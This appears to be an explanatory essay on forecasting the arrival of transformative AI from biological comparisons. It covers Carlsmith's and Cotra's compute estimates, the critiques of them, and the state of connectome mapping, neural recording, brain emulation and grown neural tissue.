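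| Limit | Divide the brain's power supply by the least energy an operation can use | At most 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Compare how fast brains and supercomputers move information | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith relied most on the mechanistic method. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Neurons fire roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Simple models of a signal's effect need about one operation per signal, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thinks the same range plausibly covers learning and the neurons' decisions to fire.

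The retina turned out to be a poor basis for a precise estimate of the brain's computing power. Besides detecting edges and motion, it anticipates movement and adapts to different lighting. Recent neural networks that imitate it more fully use 10,000 to 100,000 times as many operations as Moravec allowed, though they may use far more than the job requires. Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is between 1,000 and a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

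Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. A dozen of the 2022 graphics cards, which together cost about $20,000, reach the central estimate if they have enough memory and can exchange data fast enough. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, hundreds of times the central estimate. Carlsmith stressed that such hardware would not by itself produce human-level machines, because someone must also create the software, and training an AI system takes far more computation than running it once.

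### Cotra's biological anchors

According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), replaced the speed of a brain with the total computation needed to train a model. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

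The model first estimates how much computation such training would have needed with 2020 methods. Cotra used several biological quantities as possible estimates and called them anchors.

The **lifetime anchor** treats childhood as a training run. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs

10^9 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^24 FLOP.

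Cotra thought this estimate was much too low. GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and babies may inherit useful expectations about faces, objects and language. Cotra therefore raised the median to 10^27 FLOP. She also reasoned that if very small training runs could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it. Excluding those small runs moved the median to about 10^28 FLOP.

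The **neural network anchors** assume that the model must be about as powerful as a brain, but that it will learn as slowly as existing AI systems do. Here

training computation = F × H × N.

F is the computation the model performs while handling as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times the estimate for the brain, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. N is the number of examples the model needs, which rises with its number of parameters, or adjustable numbers. Cotra expected the model to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. H, the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a business might have to wait months.

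Cotra considered H the most uncertain quantity and split this anchor into three versions, with typical horizons of 32 seconds, about nine hours (roughly 32,000 seconds) and one year. With roughly 10^14 examples, the total for the middle version is 10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14, or about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

The **genome anchor** uses the same formula with a horizon of several years, but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and engineers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra doubted that they could find one quickly, because they would have to design a network with less than a millionth of the usual number of parameters for its computing power.

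The **evolution anchor** is the total computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, over roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

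| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than evolution | Not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgements, and each anchor has a wide range around its median.

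### From anchors to a date

The rest of the model estimates when a developer could afford each amount, using three trends. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises the assumptions:

- **Algorithms:** better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit.
- **Prices:** the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and levels off after a millionfold fall.
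- **Spending:** after a rapid rise to 2025, the budget for the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

Cotra estimated a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the median was 2090 under her conservative settings and 2040 under her aggressive ones.

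In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own estimate earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The estimate moved partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast and training with short horizons looked more promising than before, and partly because she had lowered the bar for calling an AI transformative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra reported that forecasts of software engineering ability made in January 2026 already looked much too conservative.

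### The trend that mattered most

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error in Cotra's model to a single trend. Cotra forecast spending and prices fairly accurately, including the huge investment in data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch AI later measured the gain at 200%, a tripling. Over ten years, 30% a year makes each operation about 14 times as useful, while a yearly tripling makes it 59,000 times as useful.

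Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 program, by a factor of 44, or a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because nobody could directly optimise the training of a model that did not yet exist. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old, easy ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecasting model.

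Economists and engineers often multiply the amount of computation by the gain in efficiency to get "effective" computation. According to Alexander, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. The medium-horizon anchor was about eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3, a gap that would take 20 years to close at the slower rate and less than 11 at the faster one.

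Alexander also reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's date, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. This makes the forecast seem robust, but it also means that the detailed biological comparisons affected the date less than one rough assumption about algorithms. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but only the arrival of such an AI can confirm the date.

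### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this approach in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that matching the totals doesn't help predict when machine intelligence will arrive. Similarly, a brain consumes about 20 watts, but that doesn't imply machine intelligence will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

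The amount of computation a task needs depends on the method. A better algorithm can do the same job with a thousandth of the operations, and a bad one may fail however long it runs. So although computation seems a better yardstick than electricity because it is closer to thinking, on this view the trend has no fixed threshold to cross until somebody knows how to build the machine, and by then the biological comparison is no longer needed. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find new methods well before 2050, so he expected machine intelligence sooner than Cotra did.

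*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* defends the objection with arithmetic. If someone multiplies five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the answer is typically wrong by a factor of only about 4.6. This method works for counting car dealerships because every factor has some bearing on the answer. If one factor is irrelevant, the estimate can be wrong by any amount, and averaging it with other estimates doesn't help if they came from the same faulty reasoning. The essay's main example is the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by worms.

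Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. He defends a more modest use of the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If blind natural selection produced human intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, engineers who can choose their goals and measure progress should need less. Evolution therefore gives a rough upper limit on the computation needed, even if intelligent machines work nothing like brains.

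Cotra had evidence that machine learning is more efficient than evolution. DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II* at a professional level. Cotra estimated that evolution performed more than that every second. If AI needed as much computation as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

The lifetime figure is a weaker lower limit. A brain shows that 10^24 FLOP can be enough for one kind of learner with a head start from evolution, but a machine might be able to learn with less.

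These limits are 17 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that an exponential trend would cover in about 31 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, or 17 years at 10.7-fold. The limits can therefore narrow a date considerably if growth continues for that long. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that, for this reason, the model was mainly a restatement of the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. The criticism is fair for the high anchors, which no developer could afford without decades of further growth.

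Yudkowsky was right that the link between training computation and ability could change. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* points out that earlier GPT models each used about 100 times as much training computation as the last, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about two and a half times as much as GPT-4. Much of the later progress came from letting models compute for longer when answering. Alexander thinks this change is too small to count as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky predicted.

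Adding computation was nevertheless one of the main ways AI improved after 2020, as Cotra had expected and contrary to the view that hardware totals are a poor guide to ability. But a forecaster could have made her successful bet on larger training runs without estimating the computing power of brains or evolution.

### What does evolution's success show?

The evolutionary upper limit also depends on Earth's history being typical. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. This argument is subject to a selection effect, because even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did. Our existence may therefore be weak evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

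The evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation needed to repeat evolution, would be higher if human-level intelligence evolved by luck. If only one in a million planets with simple animals went on to produce human-level intelligence, a programmer should expect to simulate about a million evolutionary histories to get it, which would take 10^47 FLOP instead of 10^41.

How serious this objection is depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption, a theory gains credibility in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. Intelligent beings would be much more common if intelligence evolved easily, so our existence is strong evidence that it does, and the objection disappears. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. In a universe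 large enough to contain observers even if intelligence rarely evolves, our existence tells us almost nothing about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so we need other evidence.

Shulman and Bostrom found evidence on how easily intelligence evolves in animals outside the human line. Octopuses and crows solve problems and remember well, but the last ancestor that humans shared with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. The selection effect guarantees intelligence only in our own ancestors, not in octopuses, so evolution probably produces such abilities fairly easily once simple nervous systems exist.

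The timing of evolution also suggests that at most a few very unlikely steps toward intelligence came after the first nervous systems. If the path to intelligence had included many such steps, then on the rare planets where all of them happened, they would tend to be spread evenly over the habitable period. The roughly 600 million years since the first nervous systems are a small part of Earth's habitable period.

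Shulman and Bostrom concluded that these considerations remove the objection wholly or partly, depending on which assumption is right. Other animals provide no evidence about the final step to human language and science, which happened only once.

The upper limit also has a more practical weakness, because Cotra's total covers the animals' nervous systems but not the world they lived in. A programmer who repeated evolution would also have to simulate food, predators, bodies and weather in enough detail for intelligence to be useful. Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that 10^41 FLOP is therefore unsafe as an upper bound. AI developers have so far avoided this extra computation by training on text and other data that people had already produced.

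### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

Some critics suspect that forecasters' dates reflect their hopes more than their calculations. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that the predicted dates roughly matched the years in which the colleagues would turn 70. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that favourable predictions about future technology tend to fall just within the predictor's lifetime.

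Moravec and Kurzweil were both born in 1948. Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain when he was in his seventies or early eighties, and Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029, when he will be 81. But anyone can find matching cases by choosing which predictions to count. Kurzweil also predicts the singularity for 2045, when he will be 97.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the claim in 2012 with 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The dates ranged from long before the predictors' expected deaths to long after them, with no cluster near the end of life. However, more than a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and experts showed the same pattern. A forecaster's calculation can still be right even if the forecaster has a motive for choosing a date, so critics have to check its steps.

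### The thresholds in 2026

AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so comparisons with the largest models of 2026 rely on estimates. Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 in 2023, and GPT-4.5 used more than 10^26 in early 2025. If the largest runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year after that, the rate Alexander takes from Epoch AI for computation alone, they would have reached roughly 10^27 FLOP by late 2026.

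10^27 FLOP is about 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime and a hundred-trillionth of the evolution anchor. But Cotra based her thresholds on the algorithms of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since, 10^27 FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as about 7 × 10^29 FLOP would have in 2020.

| Threshold | FLOP | Position in late 2026, allowing for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
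| Human lifetime, unadjusted | 10^24 | Passed in 2022, even without the allowance |
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | Passed about 70-fold |
| Short-horizon anchor | 10^31 | About 14 times short |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | About 4,000 times short |
| Medium-horizon anchor | 3 × 10^34 | About 40,000 times short |
| Long-horizon anchor | 10^38 | About 140 million times short |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | About 140 billion times short |

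These positions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because the size of the largest runs is extrapolated and efficiency gains differ between tasks.

The unadjusted lifetime figure has failed as a threshold for transformative AI. Developers passed it in 2022, and four years later AI had not changed the world economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Brain-speed thresholds failed in the same way, because supercomputers passed them long before anyone had a capable program to run. The adjusted lifetime anchor is harder to judge because Cotra treated 10^28 as the middle of a wide range. Passing it without a transformation counts against the anchor but doesn't rule it out.

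The short-horizon anchor looks more plausible than it did in 2020. Developers train language models largely to predict the next word, which gives feedback almost immediately, yet the models can do work that takes people hours. If short feedback can teach long tasks, less computation may be enough for transformative AI. Alexander considers the anchor ruled out because AI models can already complete tasks lasting seconds or minutes without being transformative. But Cotra's horizon measures how long training has to wait for feedback, not the length of task a trained model can complete.

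Nobody has tested the higher anchors, because no training run has come close to them. If transformative AI arrives in the next few years, they will prove far too high as estimates, though the evolution anchor will still be correct as an upper limit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that models based on computation now centre on the 2030s, but that too few forecasts have known outcomes to judge how reliable such models are.

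## What would it take to copy, grow or enhance a brain?

Cotra's anchors use biology only to estimate an amount of computation, and engineers would still have to find the program. Other proposals would use the brain itself. Engineers might copy a brain into a computer, biologists might grow neural tissue and train it, or parents might use genetic tests to have more intelligent children. Trend forecasters have the most data on copying, which has by far the longest record of measurements.

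### What counts as a copy

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain neuron by neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a detailed roadmap for building one. They distinguish an emulation, which has to produce the original's behaviour through the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to match the outward behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would contain the memory.

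Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers could emulate a brain with little understanding of how intelligence works. They would need a complete list of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. The complexity brake would then apply only to working out those rules. The argument assumes that an emulation can ignore detail below some level, as an engineer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring its electrons. If the brain has no such level, because tiny molecular events constantly change what the whole brain does, emulation is infeasible. Most participants at a 2007 workshop expected the right level to lie between a network of simple firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each cell.

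Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three parts:

1. Recording activity in living animals, with electrodes or with microscopes that detect a glow from active neurons.
2. Mapping the wiring of a dead brain. Researchers cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the errors. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.
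3. Simulating the neurons on a computer, adjusting the model until its activity matches the recordings, and connecting it to a virtual or robotic body.

The 2008 roadmap divided the work differently, into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the model. Under that plan, researchers would estimate the properties of neurons largely from the scan. By 2025, recording living brains had become a separate requirement, because nobody had found a reliable way to infer what a neuron does from what it looks like.

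### Why wiring is not enough

A simple and widely used model of a neuron shows what a connectome leaves out:

τ · dV/dt = V₀ − V + Σ wⱼ · sⱼ(t)

Here V is the neuron's voltage and V₀ its resting level. The signals from neighbour j are sⱼ, and the weight wⱼ measures how strongly they affect the neuron. The constant τ sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

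A connectome shows which weights are not zero, and the number and size of the junctions suggest how large those weights are. But whether a weight is positive or negative depends on the chemical one neuron releases and the receptors on the other, and electron microscope images reveal little about either. The values of τ and the threshold depend on proteins in the cell's membrane, which are also mostly invisible in the images. The weights also change as an animal learns, but images of a dead brain record only a single moment.

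In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the head of the worm *C. elegans* and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. Researchers have identified 461 pairings of such chemicals with their receptors in *C. elegans*.

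Recordings can supply some of the missing values, but they are often not enough, because different sets of weights can fit the same recording. If two neurons always fire together, for example, one may be driving the other, or both may be responding to a third. To find out which, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes.

### From worm to human

The worm has only 300 neurons. John White and colleagues traced them with coloured pens on printed images and published the connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, but they have still recorded activity from only about half of the neurons at once, and only for minutes at a time. The best models reproduce a realistic zigzag crawl and simple responses to the surroundings. Artificial neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict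 the activity of real neurons for up to about 20 seconds.

The fruit fly is the largest animal with a finished connectome. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord that was published in September 2026 and contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* (Neuroscience News) reports a similar map by a team led from Harvard and Princeton. With wiring maps of several flies, researchers can begin to see which differences between brains are individual and which depend on sex.

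In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used an earlier map of a female fly's brain to build a model with about 140,000 simplified neurons. They copied the real wiring and inferred from the brain images whether each connection excites or inhibits. When they fed the model signals from taste neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in a real fly. Wiring alone evidently carries a lot of information about function. But the researchers tested only a few behaviours, and most of the simulated brain stayed silent.

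In March 2026, Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly body, and its chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains why many neuroscientists objected. The brain model sent commands such as "walk forward" or "turn left" to controllers that could already move a fly's legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that work, and the model had none of them. A short script with rules such as "if there is dust, groom" could have produced a very similar video.

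Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), concedes much of this. Its engineers chose some links between brain and body by hand, the visual activity shown on screen had little effect on behaviour, and the model largely lacked learning and internal states such as hunger. A more informative test would be to scramble the wiring and see whether the virtual fly behaves any worse. The new connectomes include the nerve cord and could supply the missing wiring, but not the missing chemistry.

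The most useful new data come from zebrafish. In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen, 2026) reports both kinds of data for most of the neurons in a single larval zebrafish. The team recorded the neurons while the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then sliced and imaged the same brain. The draft connectome has about 140,000 neurons, according to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*. Harvard and Google have released images of a second fish in which about 22% of the 187,053 cells carry a label for one of two genes, which indicates whether the cell excites or inhibits others. With such data, researchers can test directly how well structure predicts activity.

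Brain mapping is much further behind in mammals. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons. A piece of human brain the same size contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete, about ten animals | About half the neurons | Crawling and simple responses |
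| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete, both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Larval zebrafish | About 140,000 | Complete draft | About 80% of the brain, slowly | Eye movements and some swimming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | About 1% | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth | Tiny samples, in patients | Every neuron, with guessed wiring |

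### The falling cost of a connectome

Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the inflation-adjusted cost of the first worm connectome at about $16,500 per neuron, and that of recent projects on small animals at about $100. The cost fell 165-fold over the 38 years to about 2024, halving about every 5.2 years.

The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows the cost heading towards $1 per neuron by 2030. That would take another 6.6 halvings in six years, or one every 11 months. The projection therefore assumes that new methods will make costs fall more than five times as fast as they have in the past.

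At $1 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost about $70 million and a human one $86 billion. To map a human brain for less than $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

| Halving time | Year cost reaches $1 per neuron | Year cost reaches $0.01 per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 years, as in 1986–2024 | 2058 | 2093 |
| 11 months, as the projection requires | 2030 | 2036 |

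The two assumptions give dates for a billion-dollar human connectome that are 57 years apart. The historical record is weak evidence about which assumption is more accurate, because it consists mainly of three large efforts, on the worm, the fly and the zebrafish.

The metric also means different things for different species. Schons reports that checking one fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has many more branches, can take 40 hours or more. In rodents, checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. If mammals start from $1,000 instead of $100, each date in the table moves 3.3 halvings later, which is 17 years at the old pace and three years at the new one.

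### A mouse brain and its proofreaders

The best-known estimate for a whole mouse brain comes from the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation. According to Schons, Wellcome estimated in 2023 that imaging the brain would take 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, cost $200–300 million, and produce about 500 petabytes of images. Proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing errors, would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project might take 17 years.

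Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with existing technology. That is about three hours for each of the 70 million neurons, far less than the 40 hours Schons gives for a difficult one. The estimate may therefore be low for a map in which people check every branch.

Automated tracing could lower these costs more than any improvement in microscopes. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a system that joins fragments of neurons and rejects combinations with implausible shapes. It learned what neurons look like from thousands of examples that people had checked. According to Schons, it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. The same reduction in Wellcome's estimate would leave 1,250 person-years of work, costing roughly $90–260 million.

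The total would fall less than 80-fold, because the other steps would cost as much as before. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation that develops mapping tools, adapts Wellcome's figures and includes $800 million over two years to align the images and trace the neurons by computer. With imaging at $300 million, the original total is $8–22 billion. Cutting the cost of proofreading 80-fold would reduce it to about $1.2–1.4 billion, most of it for aligning and tracing. Schons is more optimistic, suggesting that a combination of new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

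No one has yet shown such savings on a whole brain. Januszewski and Jain, whose team built PATHFINDER, still say that checking a fly brain takes years of human effort. Janelia expects proofreading the zebrafish brain to take about 35 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Even if mouse and human neurons were no harder to proofread than a fish's, a mouse brain would take 17,500 person-years and a human brain more than 20 million.

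Other methods would make the neurons easier to tell apart. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that expands it by up to about twenty times in each direction, so ordinary light microscopes can show the junctions between neurons. E11 Bio gives each neuron a different combination of proteins, a coloured barcode that lets software match up separated pieces of the same neuron. Both methods also reveal molecules that electron microscopes miss.

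A more radical method avoids tracing neurons through images. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes how Boxuan Zhao's group mapped more than 1,000 mouse neurons by giving each its own RNA sequence, collecting the junctions between neurons, and reading which two sequences occurred together in each junction. If the method works at scale, the cost of a connectome could depend on the cost of sequencing, which has fallen much faster than the cost of tracing images.

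### How many neurons can researchers record?

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. The largest recordings then covered a few hundred neurons. At that pace, researchers would record every neuron in a human brain at once in about 2220.

Progress has since been faster, mainly because researchers moved from electrodes to imaging. Stevenson and Kording's trend came largely from electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrode recordings went from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand, which implies a doubling every four or five years. Imaging of glowing neurons went from a few thousand to about a million in the mouse, doubling roughly every two years. If that rate continued, imaging would cover a whole mouse brain in the late 2030s and a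 human brain in the late 2050s, more than 150 years earlier than the 2011 trend implied.

But imaging records more neurons partly by measuring each one less often. A microscope that records a million neurons might measure each about 20 times a second, while Schons uses 200 measurements a second as the standard for capturing fast firing. A better metric is the number of neurons multiplied by the number of measurements per second. By this metric, today's best recordings collect about 20 million values a second. A whole mouse brain would require 14 billion, or 700 times as many, and a human brain 17 trillion, or 860,000 times as many.

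Even the past growth of this metric is uncertain. Schons says data rates have increased 1,000-fold in 40 years, but the neuron counts and speeds given for the start and end of that period imply an increase of about 20,000-fold. The project's summary gives a fivefold increase per decade, or about 600-fold in 40 years. Zanichelli and colleagues find a hundredfold increase since 2008 alone. The doubling time could therefore be anywhere from about two and a half years to more than four.

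Whichever figure is right, the trend faces physical obstacles. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can follow single neurons only near the surface, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers mapping a dead brain don't face these obstacles, because they can slice it, stain it and take as long as they need.

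Recording more neurons does not always bring an emulation closer. Researchers can record a million neurons in a mouse but have never recorded all 300 in a worm. The worm bends into loops as it crawls, and its head moves nearly twice its own width every second, so software loses track of the cells. Each species tends to need its own solution to problems like these.

The researchers propose to get around the limit by learning how structure relates to activity in small animals, where they can measure both, and then predicting activity from structure alone in large ones. Schons calls this speculative. It would work only if the rules carry over from fish and flies to mammals, and nobody has tested that on the scale of a whole brain.

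### Data before hardware

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies a shortage of good experimental data, not of computers, as the main barrier to better emulations. The worm is the clearest evidence. Schons calculates that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, nearly seven times as many as a worm has, and the worm's wiring diagram has existed since 1986. Researchers have therefore had enough computing power and a wiring diagram for four decades, but they still cannot reproduce everything the worm does.

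Schons estimates that the simplest useful model of a mouse brain would run on about 20 graphics processors, and that a human one would need about 20,000. The machines would spend most of their time moving data between processors instead of calculating. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed, taking about ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain activity. But the team had estimated the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only 600 connections, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. The experiment showed that a computer can run a model of that size, but it did not show that the model works like a brain.

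Earlier forecasters paid more attention to hardware, which had the best data. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing speed required at each level of detail and extended the trend in its price:

| Level of detail | Speed required (FLOP/s) | Affordable for $1 million, fast trend | Slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple firing neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
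| Chemicals within each neuron | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The earliest of these dates has passed without success. At the price of the graphics card that Nvidia launched in late 2022, $1 million bought about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a twentieth of what the simplest model requires. The uncertainty about biology is larger than the uncertainty about prices, since the computing requirements of the three levels span a factor of ten million. The required speeds are higher than most estimates of the brain's own computing power because an emulation has to copy the brain's mechanism as well as match its abilities.

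Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the other requirements. In each of 100,000 imagined futures, the model drew a date for each requirement at random and took the latest:

arrival = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience).

In the model, brain emulation had a 50% chance of arriving before 2064, assuming it ever arrives. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the model's futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% and hardware in 32%, so the most likely bottleneck depended on the choice of data. The dates for neuroscience were guesses. Sandberg pointed out that nobody can tell how long an open-ended scientific problem will take without knowing what kind of problem it is.

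More recent forecasts give somewhat earlier dates. Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, the first mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic, and allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. The Allen Institute gave similar dates in May 2026, but one of its scientists helped write the 2025 report, so this is hardly independent support.

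The first human emulation would probably combine data from many brains, and would not preserve anyone's memories or personality. Computation-based forecasts of machine intelligence now centre on the 2030s, and even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is later than that. Faster AI could speed up tracing and modelling, but Schons doubts it would shorten the whole project as much, because many steps involve preparing and imaging physical tissue.

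### Growing neural tissue

Biologists can also grow living neurons and try to make them compute. They start from stem cells, which can turn into many types of cell, and either spread the neurons over a chip or let them form an organoid, a small ball of tissue that develops some of the structure of a brain.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2022, Brett Kagan of the Australian company Cortical Labs and colleagues connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. Electrodes stimulated the neurons in a pattern that represented the ball's position, and activity in certain areas of the culture moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, regular signal after a hit and several seconds of irregular stimulation after a miss. In 20-minute sessions, the cultures' rallies were longer in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. Cultures without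 this feedback did not improve in the same way.

The neurons' behaviour therefore changed in response to the consequences of their activity, but the gains were small and the rallies remained short. The culture could improve without understanding the game. Irregular stimulation may simply disrupt the pattern of activity that came before a miss, while patterns that lead to hits persist.

The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", by which the researchers meant that the cells responded adaptively to sensory input. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and about 30 other scientists objected in the same journal that the evidence did not justify calling the cultures sentient or intelligent. They did not dispute that living neurons can adapt, which earlier experiments had also shown.

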